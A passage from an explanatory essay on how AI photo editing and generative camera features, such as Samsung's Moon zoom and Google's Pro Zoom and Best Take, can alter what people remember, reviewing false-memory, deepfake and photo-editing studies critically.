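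Some of the errors also involve no false recollection. The team balanced its questions between things the edits had added and things they had removed. Someone who says there was a stop sign, when it was added in Photoshop, reports something that was not there, but someone who denies having seen military uniforms that were in the first picture may simply have forgotten them, with no reminder in the later picture. Such forgetting still reduces accuracy, which matters in the team's example of a filter that deletes bystanders from what turns out to be a crime scene. But it is a weaker finding than the implanting of memories claimed in the paper's title.

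The experiment establishes that people's reports about a picture shift towards an edited version they see later, after a single viewing and with no social pressure.

### A label that every group saw

Participants knew the pictures had been changed in some way, because the introduction mentioned a filter and the label said "AI-enhanced", but errors still rose. The paper suggests that passive labels may therefore be insufficient, which is reasonable if it means only that this label did not prevent the effect. How much the label helped is unknown, because no group saw the edited pictures without it. The wording was also mild, since "enhanced" suggests sharper detail or better colour, and few people would take it as a warning that a military vehicle had been added.

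Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, included the missing comparison. A deepfake is a video in which AI makes a person appear to do or say something they did not. In one of their experiments, 275 Americans watched a fictional local official apparently admit to taking a bribe, then rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). The average rating was 2.14 among people who saw the deepfake without a warning and 0.62 among those who first read that this particular video was a deepfake. In a control version, slot machine noise drowned out the confession, and the average rating was −0.29.

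The warning removed about three-fifths of the video's influence. Across Clark and Lewandowsky's three experiments, most people still relied on the fake confession, including people who said they believed the warning. Clark and Lewandowsky caution that participants were judging a made-up story and may have treated the video as a clue within it. They also measured judgements of guilt, not memory. Even so, the result makes it plausible that the pictures would have misled people more without the MIT label.

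### Moving pictures, still pictures and words

In the MIT experiment, turning images into videos had less effect than editing them. Video added 0.6 wrong answers when the images were unedited and 0.9 when they were edited, but neither increase was statistically significant. Editing added 1.5 wrong answers for stills and 1.8 for videos. Other results suggest that video did have an effect. People who saw videos of edited images gave fewer correct answers than those who saw edited stills, and were more confident when wrong. This effect may not come from motion itself, because the generator had to add five seconds of events that the still did not show, and these may have included more false details.

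No group in that experiment read a false description, so it can't show whether pictures mislead more than words. In their 2023 paper *Face/Off*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues tested this with films. They told 436 people about four real remakes of well-known films and two invented ones, such as a version of *The Matrix* starring Will Smith. Three of the remakes came with only a short written description, and the other three also had a clip. The clips for invented remakes were deepfakes from the internet.

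On average, 49% of people reported remembering an invented film, and the clips made no reliable difference compared with text for any of the four films. For *The Shining* with Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie, the rate was 40% with the clip and 39% with the text. For *The Matrix*, it was 39% with the clip and 45% with the text.

The 49% figure overstates false memory, because anyone who said they had heard of a remake counted as remembering it, even if they had seen none of it. The highest rate, 73%, was for an invented remake of *Captain Marvel*, and some people may have been thinking of the real film from 2019. When the researchers then said that some of the films might be fake, participants rated the invented ones at 30 out of 100 for being real, compared with 66 for the genuine ones. Many of the "memories" were evidently weak beliefs that people gave up after this warning. Clips did not make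 the invented films more believable at that point, as those with a clip scored 29 and those with text alone scored 30.

Like Garry and Wade in the balloon studies, Murphy and colleagues think words distort memory so effectively because they leave more to the imagination. They suggest that researchers may have underestimated how easily words alone can do this, which seems a better interpretation than concluding that deepfakes are harmless.

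There is little other evidence. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025), a review of the literature up to April 2024, found 22 studies of how deepfakes affect beliefs, memory or behaviour. Only two, the film study and an earlier one with invented news stories, measured memory, and neither found video more misleading than text. Gillian Murphy worked on both studies and the review, so confirmation from another laboratory would be useful.

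Words can also change people's memories of something they have watched. Flam's *AI doesn't just lie — it can make you believe it* describes another experiment by the MIT team, in which participants watched footage of an armed robbery and then answered a chatbot's questions. Some of the questions were misleading, such as one about a security camera near where the robbers had parked their car. The footage showed no car, but about a third of the people who were asked such questions later recalled the robbers arriving in one, and the false memory was still there a week later. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a similar result for chatbots that slipped small errors into a conversation.

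A realistic picture may still make a false claim easier to believe. In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) showed 212 Americans 20 false headlines with AI-made images and 20 true ones with real photographs. Participants rated both the realism of the images and their belief in the headlines from 0 to 10. Each extra point of realism they saw in an AI-made image was associated with about a third of a point more belief in the false headline. However, participants inclined to accept a headline might also have found its picture more realistic. Every headline had a picture, so the experiment could not show how much pictures increased belief compared with the words alone.

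Guo and colleagues also found that participants' average belief in the false headlines fell from 4.1 to 2.1 after they read that the headlines were false. It fell about as far for realistic images as for unrealistic ones. The headlines were about news that participants had not experienced, so this result does not show that a correction would restore someone's memory of an event they had experienced, such as a wedding.

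Together, these experiments give no good reason to think that AI-made pictures influence memory in ways that words cannot. An edited photograph differs from words because a family keeps it and treats it as the record of the day.

### From strangers' pictures to one's own

The MIT participants knew the wedding only from a photograph they had seen for about five seconds, and they had to tell it from a very similar one they saw a few minutes later. The girl from the lake also remembers the cold water, the wet dog and her cousin's joke, and her memory of being there differs in kind from her memory of a picture. That should make the two easier to keep apart, at least at first. But her other memories of the day protect a detail only if they bear on it, and remembering the dog doesn't help her remember what colour the sky was.

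For the same reason, some of the edits would not mislead a family looking at its own album. Nobody would misremember their cousin's ethnicity because of an app, so the high error rate for changes to people probably overstates the danger to those who know the people in the picture. Edited expressions could still mislead them, because guests may well forget whether the bride was smiling at a particular moment, and phone software can now change a smile. Of the edits in the experiment, the altered time of day is most like the father's blue sky.

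The effect of the delay is harder to judge. After a few minutes, people's memory of the original was still fresh, which should have helped them resist the edit, but their memory of the edited version was even fresher. Over ten years, the girl's own memory of the sky would fade, while seeing the picture on the wall would keep renewing the false one. Pataranutaporn and colleagues expect the effect to grow with repeated exposure, and what psychologists know about forgetting makes that likely, but nobody has measured it. Their experiment tested people once, on the same day, and every deepfake study in the review by Ching and colleagues also measured its outcome immediately after viewing.

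There seems to be no published replication of the experiment, either with the same pictures or with people's own. In a fairly simple one, researchers could photograph volunteers on an outing, give some of them edited prints to keep, and ask all of them about the day a year later.

Researchers planning such a study would also have to decide who edits the pictures. Pataranutaporn and colleagues at MIT designed their experiment around pictures that other people or automatic filters had changed. They suspect that people who edit their own pictures eventually forget doing so and are then no less prone to false memories than the participants were, but they did not test this.

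## A 2026 study of people editing their own photographs

Experiments on false memory have mostly left out people who edit their own pictures. In a study presented at CHI in 2026, Wu and colleagues watched 12 people edit their own pictures and then interviewed them. The researchers wanted to know what people are trying to do when they alter a picture of their own past, and did not test anyone's memory. They found that people often try to match "felt memory", the paper's term for how a person feels a past moment was, as distinct from what a camera recorded.

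### Four questions about each photograph

The participants were six women and six men in Australia, aged from their twenties to their fifties. Half had never used generative AI or had tried it only once or twice. Each brought three photographs that mattered to them, about one, five and ten years old. In a 90-minute session at a university in Sydney, they typed instructions into an image model called Flux.1 Kontext.

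The researchers asked participants four questions about each photograph: whether they would change anything to better reflect how they had felt, before sharing the memory with others, before framing the picture or putting it in an album, or to better match what they remembered. Participants declined 39 of these 144 invitations to edit. The other 105 each led to a typed prompt and an edited picture. One prompt could ask for several changes, so the researchers counted 133 edit requests, of which 16 failed. They sorted the requests by the reasons participants gave afterwards.

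| Purpose of the edit | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening a mood or feeling | 29 | 21.8% |
| Making the story clearer to other people | 25 | 18.8% |
| Improving someone's appearance | 22 | 16.6% |
| Removing distractions | 17 | 12.8% |
| Adding something to prompt a memory | 14 | 10.5% |
| Matching the person's memory | 10 | 7.5% |
| Creative or symbolic expression | 10 | 7.5% |
| Technical improvement | 6 | 4.5% |

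Wu and colleagues conclude that participants put felt memory ahead of factual accuracy. All 12 said something similar in their interviews, but their editing requests support the conclusion less clearly. Only 7.5% of requests aimed to match a memory. Almost three times as many aimed to strengthen a mood, and someone who makes a happy picture happier may be making the day look better than they remember it. When asked directly about matching their memory, participants declined 15 times out of 36, more often than for any other question. The first question also invited people to think about feelings, so the study is weak evidence of how often they edit for that reason at home.

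### Sunshine and birthday balloons

One woman remembered a day as unbearably hot, but her photograph of it looked overcast, so she had the model add sunshine "to restore the hot weather". Her memory and the photograph did not conflict, because a day can be both hot and overcast. A camera does not record heat, so the photograph lacked what she remembered best, and the added sunshine conveyed some of the heat she had felt. She also said "I'm happy even though it's not real", which became the paper's title. But anyone who finds the edited picture in ten years will probably conclude that the sun was shining.

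Another woman had a five-year-old photograph of herself in front of yellow balloons that spelled "Happy Birthday". The letters were a mess, and she asked the model to make them neat and complete so that other people would understand the scene more easily. The model misspelled "Birthday" and changed parts of the background she had not mentioned. She liked the new version anyway and said it was closer to what she remembered. She explained that some of the letters had fallen off by the time of the photograph, but that the balloons had looked like the edited ones when she opened the door and first saw them. She gave the picture four out of five for realness.

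If she is right, her memory and the photograph are both accurate but are of different moments. The edited picture matches neither, since the balloons never had that misspelling. She gave this explanation after seeing the edit, so the interview can't show whether she had already remembered complete letters or the new picture helped her imagine them. She said that after the editing she felt "like my memory has been altered".

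All 12 participants said that editing made them notice new details or associations, which often reminded them of events they had forgotten. This may be a benefit of editing, but they had also spent more than an hour looking at meaningful photographs and talking about them to an interested researcher, which would probably bring back memories without any AI. The study had no comparison group that only looked and talked. The researchers also had no independent record of the events, so they could not tell recovered memories from invented ones. Interviews are good evidence of how editing felt and why people say they did it, but 12 interviews can't show how common these motives are or whether anyone's memory changed.

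### Backgrounds and faces

Participants rated the realness of each edited picture from 1 to 5, where 3 meant as realistic as the original. Changes to the surroundings averaged 4.16 and changes to people 3.30. Changes to faces averaged lowest, at 2.80. The few changes to the weather averaged 4.75, and one man rated a picture with added sunlight as more real than his photograph of the cloudy day. Wu and colleagues infer that people judged realness by their felt memory. That may be true of the sunlight, but removing things, such as people in the background, also averaged 4.29, and it is hard to see how removing people who were there makes a scene more real. Some participants may have been rating how convincing the edit looked.

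Nine of the 12 participants were clear about what they would and would not change. They were comfortable changing the light or widening the background, but one woman said that altering a face made the photograph feel like "looking at another person".

Sixteen requests were nevertheless for changes to a face, and another 29 were for changes to clothing, bodies or posture. Participants often disliked the results of these edits. The model gave some Asian participants broad, white-toothed smiles, and one of them said, "It doesn't feel like my own smile." A good result could remove the objection. One woman said that her face in one edited picture "doesn't look like me" but called another "actually very beautiful". People may therefore become more willing to change faces as the tools improve.

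Editing backgrounds was less harmless than participants assumed. When one woman removed the people behind her in a picture, the model also deleted a landmark on the pier. For a moment she could not tell which of two places she was looking at.

The woman who added the sunshine also had the model widen a photograph from a fishing trip to show the whole boat. She valued the result because she thought that in time "I might forget what the boat looked like." But the model had to invent the parts of the boat outside the original frame, so the picture will be least reliable about the boat's appearance, which is what she wants it to preserve. Participants rated this type of edit, which extends a scene beyond its edges, highest on average for both realness and emotional connection.

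### The case for editing as remembering

The argument for such editing starts from the fact that people reconstruct a day when they remember it, including the heat, nerves and relief that a camera doesn't record. A photograph captures the light from one position for a fraction of a second. It can do that accurately and still give a poor idea of the day.

Families have also always shaped their own record by choosing which moments to photograph, keep and display. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research that treats this choosing and arranging as a form of memory work, and they see generative editing as the next step, from selecting pictures to constructing them. When people hang a picture to remember a day they were there for, one that restores the feeling of the day may serve that purpose better than one that shows the clouds accurately.

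Some edits were unlikely to mislead anyone. One woman had a photograph from a trip a friend had arranged ten years earlier, while she was recovering from difficult experiences. She asked the model to add a dark root with a white flower on the floor beside her to represent her growing independence. She said the picture would remind her at a glance of what she had felt.

The case is even stronger when no photograph exists. In a project called Synthetic Memories, the design studio Domestic Data Streamers uses image generators to make pictures of undocumented memories. PetaPixel's *This 'Photo' Was Made From an 84-Year-Old Woman's Memory* (2024) describes Maria, from Barcelona, who as a child used to look out from her balcony to try to spot her father in the prison across the road. The studio made a picture of that scene with her. According to Digital Scholarship's *Generative AI Can Turn Your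 Most Precious Memories into Photos*, dozens of people have had such pictures made. Since 2022 the studio has worked with immigrants and refugees, some of whose families lost their photographs when they left home.

The studio avoids making these pictures look like photographs. The project description, *Synthetic Memories*, explains that very realistic images could distort recollection by introducing "false precision". In ordinary photo editing, by contrast, people usually want an edit that nobody can detect.

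The argument from memory also has a weakness, because if people keep reconstructing their memories, a record that does not change with them is more useful. The comparison with albums is imperfect too. A family that throws out its bad pictures leaves gaps in the record, but each picture it keeps still depends on what was in front of the lens.

An edited photograph can also outlast the people who know it was edited. One man added two architectural models to a photograph from when he and his wife decided to build a house. He thought the models might help him remember if he ever developed dementia, and might teach the next generation what the family had done. The models were never on the table, but his descendants will not know that unless somebody tells them. Wu and colleagues recommend that apps show an edit history and make it easy to return to the original. This would solve much of the problem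 if the history stays with the picture and people look at it.

### Pictures in reminiscence therapy

In reminiscence therapy, a nurse or other helper uses photographs, music and stories to get a person with dementia talking about the past. According to *Artificial Intelligence as a Clinical Co-Pilot in Reminiscence Therapy*, clinical guidelines recommend this therapy to improve quality of life and cognition, but finding personal material takes skilled staff a lot of time. *Developing assistive technology to support reminiscence therapy* adds that generic pictures may not produce the desired response, although they can spare someone the frustration of failing to remember a particular event.

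Generated pictures could provide personal material for people who have few photographs. Google's *Exploring AI's creative potential in dementia care* describes a project with Domestic Data Streamers. The team interviewed Edward, a man with Alzheimer's disease, and turned his descriptions into images and videos. Work with one man can show that the method is feasible, but not whether it helps people.

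In *Generative artificial intelligence–assisted visual art therapy improves cognition, anxiety, and depression*, Zhuo, Wang and Zhuo (2026) tested a related programme with 80 older people in the Chinese city of Enshi who had mild cognitive impairment. Half joined 12 weekly group sessions. In the first three, they described a person, place or event they missed and chose the generated image that best matched their memory. Later sessions dealt with moods, life stories and hopes. A week after the programme, this group scored 1.36 standard deviations higher than the other half on a standard cognitive test, and the gap was still 1.08 after three months. Anxiety and depression were also lower.

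These effects are about twice as large as Zhuo and colleagues had expected from an earlier study of art therapy. They assigned people by neighbourhood, not at random, and the comparison group continued its routine community activities. The improvement could therefore have come from the weekly company and attention as much as from the pictures, and they credit the programme as a whole. They did not measure whether participants' memories were accurate.

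An altered picture may also help people recall more of their childhood. In an experiment with 50 healthy adults, Gupta, Bright and colleagues (2025), in *Illusory ownership of one's younger face*, used a filter to show some participants a childlike version of their own face, which moved on the screen as they moved. These participants later recalled more details of childhood events than those who saw their adult face. However, the score counted the details people reported, which were not necessarily accurate.

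Putting feeling ahead of accuracy is probably most justified in therapy, because an hour of pleasant conversation is worth having even if the bicycle in the picture is the wrong colour. But someone with dementia may be less able to notice the mistake or to remember later where the picture came from.

### Reviewing and taking photographs

Looking at pictures can strengthen true memories and create false ones at the same time. In *Modifying Memory*, St. Jacques and Schacter (2013) sent volunteers on a museum tour wearing a camera that took a photograph every 15 seconds. Two days later, the volunteers looked at sets of photographs from parts of their tour. After each set, they saw a photograph of an unvisited stop in the same exhibit and judged whether it was related to the set. Two days after that, they had to say which stops had been on their tour.

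In the second of two studies, which had 41 participants, reviewing their own photographs raised participants' correct recognition of stops they had visited from 72% to 80%, and their false recognition of stops they had not visited from 29% to 52%. Their confidence in the false answers rose by about half a point on a five-point scale, while their confidence in the correct answers stayed the same.

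Part of the rise in false answers must come from having seen the extra photographs. To test whether reliving the tour also mattered, St. Jacques and Schacter showed some parts of it from unfamiliar angles, which made the experience less vivid. False recognition then rose by 16 points instead of 23. This difference was clear only among people whose sense of reliving changed greatly with the angle, although pooling both studies gave firmer support. *Memory reconsolidation as a tool to endure encoding deficits in elderly* summarises a later experiment in which reviewing photographs increased both true and false memories in older adults too, but by less than in younger ones.

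An editing session is much like this procedure. Someone looks at a photograph, thinks hard about the day, and then sees a plausible picture of something that was not there. Three of Wu and colleagues' participants likened seeing the edited pictures to experiencing the scene again. They considered this a benefit, but in the museum study a stronger sense of reliving was associated with more false memories as well as more true ones. People who edit their own pictures have some protection because they know what changes they asked for, though they may later forget.

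Taking a photograph can also weaken memory. In *Point-and-Shoot Memories*, Henkel (2014) led 27 students around an art museum and told them to photograph some objects and only look at others. The next day, they correctly answered 55% of questions about the details of objects they had photographed, compared with 64% for those they had only looked at. In a second experiment, students had extra time with the objects they photographed but still remembered them less well, unless they had zoomed in on one part of the object. Henkel suggests that people may rely on the camera to remember for them, and that the attention needed to zoom in counteracts this.

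The basic result has held up. In three experiments, Lurie, Fabrizio and Westerman (2025, *The cost of saving*) found that people remembered pictures of art less well when they had photographed them or saved them as screenshots. Screenshots were especially harmful to memory even though they take the least effort, which suggests that distraction by the camera isn't the main cause.

The losses are modest, and the students did not choose what to photograph or look at their pictures afterwards. But if the same happens on a family outing, people will remember slightly less of it to compare with an edited picture.

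### Recognising one's own face

The participants in Sydney mostly disliked changes to faces, but people may be less resistant to small, flattering ones. *'Magic cosmetic fillers'* (Cazzato, Ellis and Makris, 2024) describes an experiment by Nicholas Epley and Erin Whitchurch in which people tended to mistake a flattering version of their face for the real one. Someone who rejects an edit that gives them a stranger's smile may therefore accept slightly larger eyes without noticing the change.

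Hung, Feldborg and colleagues (2025), in *Digital selfie editing shows sex specific associations*, had 88 Chinese students take a selfie and improve the eyes, nose and mouth with a popular app. Average satisfaction with the picture rose from 55 to 66 out of 100. In a rapid matching task, the students processed both the original and the edited face more readily than a stranger's, which suggests that they still treated the edited face as their own. The experiment did not test whether they later misremembered what they looked like.

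In *Face adaptation to artificial filter characteristics*, Buerling, Mueller and colleagues (2026) showed people heavily blurred or sharpened photographs of celebrities and then asked them to pick the original from two versions. Their choices shifted towards the filter they had just seen. The shift carried over to other people's faces and also occurred when the filtered faces had been upside down, so the researchers attribute it to general visual processing. They found no substantial evidence that the filters had changed people's stored memory of a face. However, the longest delay in these experiments was five minutes, and people may see a favourite edited picture of themselves for years.

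### No test months later

No published experiment seems to have tested people's memory months after they edited their own photographs. Wu and colleagues call for long-term studies of whether edited photographs enhance, alter or replace the original memories. Such a study would need a comparison group that spends just as long looking at its pictures and talking about them, to separate the effect of editing from that of reminiscing.

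Eight of the 12 participants worried that convincing edits might change their memories. One of them had swapped hats with a friend on a trip, and a photograph showed her in the friend's hat. During the study, she had the model replace it with her own, which she thought would make her look more energetic. She said afterwards that if the edited picture stayed on her phone, years later she "might forget the little story about swapping hats with my friend".

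## Samsung's Moon photographs and detail invented at capture

The people who edited their pictures in Sydney asked for each change and could look back at the original. A phone can also add detail before its owner sees any version of the photograph. The best-known dispute about this concerns pictures of the Moon. Samsung introduced a 100x zoom with its Galaxy S20 Ultra in 2020 and promoted it for photographing the Moon. The pictures showed crisp craters, and some owners doubted that such a small lens could capture them.

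### The blurred Moon

On 10 March 2023, the Reddit user ibreakphotos published a test of Samsung's zoom, which Wccftech's *Samsung’s Moon Shots Using The Company’s ‘Space Zoom’ Technology Are Fake* describes. The user downloaded a sharp picture of the Moon, shrank it to 170 by 170 pixels, and applied a Gaussian blur, which removes fine detail by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The user then enlarged the picture four times, which did not restore the detail, and displayed it on a monitor in a dark room. Photographed from a distance with the Samsung zoom, the monitor image gained craters that the displayed picture did not contain.

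Merging many frames can recover fine detail only if the light reaching the camera contains that detail. The light from the blurred picture contained no crater detail, so the software must have added the craters. A photograph of the real Moon would not prove this, because the lens could have captured the craters and the software could have only cleaned them up.

In an earlier test in 2021, the magazine *Input* photographed a clove of garlic and a table tennis ball against a black background, but could not get Samsung's phone to add craters to either, according to TechHQ's *Another moon conspiracy*. 9to5Google reports that *Input* concluded the phone relied heavily on AI but was taking a real picture of the Moon. The test showed only that the software didn't add craters to every pale, round object. The Reddit user instead gave it something it would recognise as the Moon, with the detail removed.

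The same user also photographed a picture of two blurred Moons side by side. The phone added detail to one and left the other blurred, but ordinary sharpening would have treated them alike. This was the user's answer to the objection that the Moon's large dark patches had survived the blur, and that strong sharpening might turn their edges into something like craters.

### Samsung's explanation

Samsung (2023) described the process five days after the first test. Since the Galaxy S21, a feature called Scene Optimizer has used a neural network to recognise the Moon and mark the area it occupies. The phone then adjusts the brightness and steadies the view. After the owner presses the shutter button, the software checks again whether to apply its "detail enhancement engine", merges more than ten frames to reduce noise, and runs the engine on the result. Owners can switch Scene Optimizer off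 in the camera settings.

Samsung did not explain where the engine's extra detail comes from, which was the point in dispute. It denied overlaying stored images, but Android Authority (2023) found the term "detail enhancement" suspicious. The denial may be literally true. A network trained on pictures of the Moon stores what it has learned as numbers, so it can produce a crater without copying one from a stored photograph, but the owner still gets a crater that the camera did not record.

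SamMobile, a news site about Samsung products, defended the company by saying that the phone combines real data from more than ten pictures. This helps explain why its photographs of the real Moon look good, but it can't explain the Reddit result, because combining pictures of a blurred screen can't recover craters that the screen doesn't show.

Samsung also promised to reduce "potential confusion" between the real Moon and a picture of it, and repeated the promise on its support page in April 2024. A phone that could distinguish the two would no longer add craters to a picture on a monitor, so the test would stop working even if the phone still processed the real Moon as before.

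Samsung mentions that the phone also darkens the sky around the Moon in early evening photographs so that the Moon stands out. This change drew less attention, but it is probably more misleading than the craters for anyone who later uses the picture to remember the evening, because it suggests the wrong time of day.

Huawei had faced a similar accusation in 2019, when a user in China claimed that the Moon mode on its P30 Pro phone pasted in stored imagery. Huawei replied that the software recognised the scene and improved its details, but did not replace the picture. MacRumors' *Samsung 'Fake' Moon Shots Controversy Puts Computational Photography in the Spotlight* (2023) presents the use of stored imagery as fact, while the Reddit post quoted in Daring Fireball's *Reddit Post Seemingly Proves That Samsung’s Galaxy S-Series ‘Moon Photos’ Are Fake* (2023) mentions it only as an accusation.

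### Why the Moon is a special case

Nearly the same side of the Moon always faces the Earth. Its phase changes, and it appears to tilt and rock a little, but its craters stay in place. Samsung built its recognition software from pictures taken from the Earth, and says that it fails if clouds cover the Moon or if the picture shows the far side. Within those limits, a network trained on enough pictures of the Moon can put craters where they belong, so the detail it invents is likely to be correct.

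Probability theory gives a way to say why this doesn't carry over to other subjects. For any possible scene,

$$P(\text{scene} \mid \text{reading}) \propto P(\text{reading} \mid \text{scene}) \times P(\text{scene})$$

The first factor on the right is how well the scene explains what the sensor recorded. The second is how likely such a scene was before anyone took the picture, which a network learns roughly from its training pictures. A sharp reading lets the first factor rule out nearly every scene but the real one, but when the reading is blurred, many scenes fit about equally well and the second factor decides between them. Relying on the second factor hardly matters for a blurred disc in the night sky, because there is only one Moon.

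A blurred face could belong to many different people. Android Authority enlarged a portrait with one diffusion algorithm and got eight portraits of slightly different people, whose eyes, eyebrows, hairlines and bone structure varied. At most one could be right, and nothing in the pictures indicated which.

Number plates are worse in one respect, because authorities deliberately make each one different. If a plate has seven characters and the blur leaves two plausible readings for each, such as an 8 or a B, there are 2⁷, or 128, possible plates. Knowing what plates usually look like helps the software draw clean characters but does little to help it choose the right plate, and the software will still produce a single sharp one. Guessing does almost no harm in a photograph of the Moon, but a wrong character on a plate can identify somebody else's car.

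Even the Moon photograph is poor evidence of anything unusual about the Moon that night. The Reddit user had in effect photographed a Moon without craters, and the phone added them to the image.

### Generative zoom on Google's phones

Samsung's engine dealt only with the Moon, but in August 2025 Google applied a generative model to almost anything far away, in a Pixel 10 Pro feature first called Pro Res Zoom and now called Pro Zoom. It works between 30x and 100x zoom. At 100x the phone uses about one four-hundredth of the area of its 48-megapixel telephoto sensor, or about 120,000 pixels, a hundredth of the number in an ordinary 12-megapixel photograph.

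Much of the difference comes from a diffusion model, which Google describes as using the few details available, "like shapes and colors", and filling in the missing information. Johnson reports in *The newest Pixels put generative AI right inside the camera* that early versions took about a minute to run on the phone and that engineers cut this to four or five seconds. The phone saves the new version beside the original, so an owner can check a doubtful detail more easily than with most capture-time processing.

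The results vary with the subject. Google recommends the feature for wildlife, landscapes and landmarks, where a slightly wrong feather or leaf does little harm. One of the first published samples showed a passenger jet with one engine detached from its wing, which Android Authority compared to a young child's drawing. The feature is especially unreliable with text. PhoneArena describes an owner whose zoomed picture contained text unrelated to that in the original. The newer Pixel 11 Pro extends the range to 120x. PetaPixel's *Google Pixel 11 Pro Review* (2026) found that its software turned writing it could not recognize into nonsense shapes, which are easier to distrust than a legible but wrong word.

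Google does not apply the model to people. If the software detects a person, it enhances only the rest of the picture. Johnson thought this wise, as she did not want a camera "hallucinating different features onto my face". However, people keep their rough original detail in an otherwise smooth scene and, according to Android Authority, look almost like stickers. The protection depends on the software detecting them, which must be hardest in the distant, blurry pictures for which Google made the feature. It also covers only the person, so if a parent zoomed in far enough at a school play, one of Google's suggested uses, the child would appear as the camera recorded them, but the model could invent parts of the scenery.

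Google has described the feature in two ways that are hard to reconcile. Isaac Reynolds, who leads its Pixel camera team, told Johnson that generative AI is "just a different algorithm with different artifacts", and that the team had tuned the zoom "to just be a picture". Google's shop page, *Get unbelievable photos from incredible distances with Pro Zoom*, advertises the feature as no longer just enhancing photographs but "intelligently creating them". The advertisement is closer to the novelist John Scalzi's objection, quoted in Six Colors' *When your camera’s zoom is an AI illustration*, that the software makes up plausible details rather than bringing out the ones that are there.

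### The Pixel 11's default and its "Minimal" look

People rarely need a 30x zoom for family photographs. The Pixel 11, which went on sale in August 2026, processes ordinary pictures much as earlier Pixels did, by merging a burst of frames and adjusting the tones. Owners can now replace the default style, which Google calls the Original Pixel look, with one of three others. They can also choose from six more for particular pictures, including one named Minimal.

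Google introduced these styles, which it calls Camera Looks, partly because tastes had diverged. In an interview that Gruber (2026) quotes, Reynolds said a growing number of people want something "more authentic or traditional, by their definition". The styles alter the processing itself rather than add a filter to a finished photograph. Zack's *7 can’t-miss updates from our Pixel 11 launch* says Google's changes included merging fewer frames "for a minimally processed feel" and rewriting the tables that convert colours.

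Griessel (2026), in *How To Keep The Pixel 11 From Overprocessing Your Photos*, describes Minimal as a mode with the AI processing "dialed way back", though the picture is still processed. Merging fewer frames leaves more noise and less smoothing, which many photographers like, and gentler tone mapping keeps dark corners dark. These choices affect how natural a picture looks but have little to do with whether it contains invented detail, since merging frames is not the step that invents it. Another option, Digi, imitates a cheap camera from the early 2000s, so Google's processing makes the picture look less processed. Raw files, which photographers usually keep as the least processed version, also carry the chosen look, although PetaPixel found that editing could largely reverse it.

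Other settings in the camera app matter more for accuracy, and Kellen (2026) explains in *Google Pixel Cameras* how to switch off three of them. Top Shot takes a burst and picks a frame, Auto Best Take blends several frames of a group so that everyone looks good, and Auto Edit improves pictures from a mode called Magic Capture, in which the phone analyses around 400 frames of a scene, chooses the stills, and can automatically crop and unblur them. Kellen writes as though owners must turn all three off, which suggests that they are on by default, and warns that some automatic editing will remain.

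He also passes on two complaints from Pixel owners in the autumn of 2026. In one picture of children on a couch, the software had placed a child's head inside an iPad. In another, it had given a person new tattoos. Nobody has established which feature was responsible, and two complaints are too few to tell how often this happens. They do show that Google's rule about people and zoom does not stop all of its software from altering people.

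### Smoothed skin and the bride in the mirror

Phones altered faces by default before they used generative models, mostly by removing detail. Noise-reduction software can remove pores and fine lines because they resemble noise. In 2018, iPhone XS owners complained that the phone smoothed their skin in selfies. Apple denied using a beauty filter, said the software had sometimes used a blurry frame as the base for merging, and fixed this in an update.

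Other phones have retouched photographs by default. Google announced in October 2020 that its phones, starting with the Pixel 4a, would leave face retouching off unless the owner turned it on. It said that filters people did not know about could harm their wellbeing by quietly setting a beauty standard. Smoothing removes detail rather than inventing it, but it also weakens the link between picture and scene, because a freckled cheek and a clear one can look the same in the photograph.

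A photograph can also be false even when the camera recorded every part of it. In November 2023 the British comedian Tessa Coates posted a picture of herself trying on a wedding dress between two mirrors. Her arms were in one position on her body and a different one in each reflection. Coates said it was an ordinary iPhone photograph, and that an employee in an Apple shop had told her the phone took a series of images from one side to the other as she moved, then joined them.

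The picture was probably an accidental panorama, although it spread as a warning about what phones do by default. Faruk Korkmaz, who makes videos about iPhones, concluded from the file's metadata that the phone had been in panorama mode, which joins strips recorded at different moments as the camera turns. Ordinary merging is unlikely to produce three poses, because it uses a single base frame wherever something moves. Auto Best Take deliberately combines different moments, and the result is harder to notice than the bride's mismatched arms because a group in which everyone is smiling looks normal.

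### The defence that every photograph is processed

Reynolds's remark about algorithms and artifacts is a version of the most common defence of these features. Laptop Mag's *Samsung refutes 'fake' Moon shot claims* pointed out that night mode and high-contrast scenes depend on merging frames, as Samsung's Moon pictures do. The defence is true but incomplete. A sensor's raw readings have to be processed to make a viewable picture, so anyone who objects to processing as such has to object to all digital photographs.

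Generative zoom differs from merging and demosaicing because its output depends less on the scene. Merging and demosaicing would have produced a different picture if the scene had been different. But when generative zoom draws individual feathers on a distant bird, the sensor may have recorded only a white smudge, which a bird with different feathers could also have produced. Intermediate cases, such as learned sharpening, don't remove this difference.

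A better argument for inventing detail is that it can bring a picture closer to the truth. The real Moon has craters, so Samsung's version resembles it more than a white blob would. In *The Pixel 10 Pro's 100x zoom is way too good* (2025), Android Authority asks whether it matters how a photograph was made if the owner likes the result. It may well not matter for a picture of the Moon or a holiday shot of a distant lighthouse.

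Invented detail matters when somebody uses the picture to find something out. A blurred photograph of a number plate is useless, but anyone can see that it is. After AI enhancement, the plate may look clear even though its characters are just as uncertain as before.

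## Google's and Apple's tools for changing faces and scenes

Many family photographs have a stranger in the background or somebody with closed eyes, and phone makers also sell tools to fix these problems. Most of these tools work in the photo app, after the owner has seen the picture, and they vary widely in how much new content they add to the image.

### Google's tools

Best Take, which Google launched in October 2023, fixes group photos in which someone's eyes are closed. Onyeukwu (2024) explains in *How Best Take makes your group photos better* that the user first takes a few pictures of a group within seconds of each other. The software checks the timestamps to find shots that belong together, looks for faces that are smiling and turned to the lens, and suggests one for each person. The user can pick different faces, and the software blends the chosen ones into a single picture.

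Google classes Best Take as non-generative because the camera recorded every face. It is less clear whether that classification fits the areas where a new face is joined to the rest of the photo. A head at a new angle can uncover a patch of wall that the old one hid, and Onyeukwu mentions that the blending and background repairs use technology adapted from features including Magic Eraser, which invents content. Any invented patches are probably small.

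Users save a Best Take picture as a copy, according to Android Central's *How to use Best Take on a Google Pixel*, so the original shots remain unless someone deletes them. The picture's details in Google Photos should still describe it as a "Composite of captured elements" years later. 9to5Google (2024) explains that such pictures use no generative AI but "don't capture a real moment".

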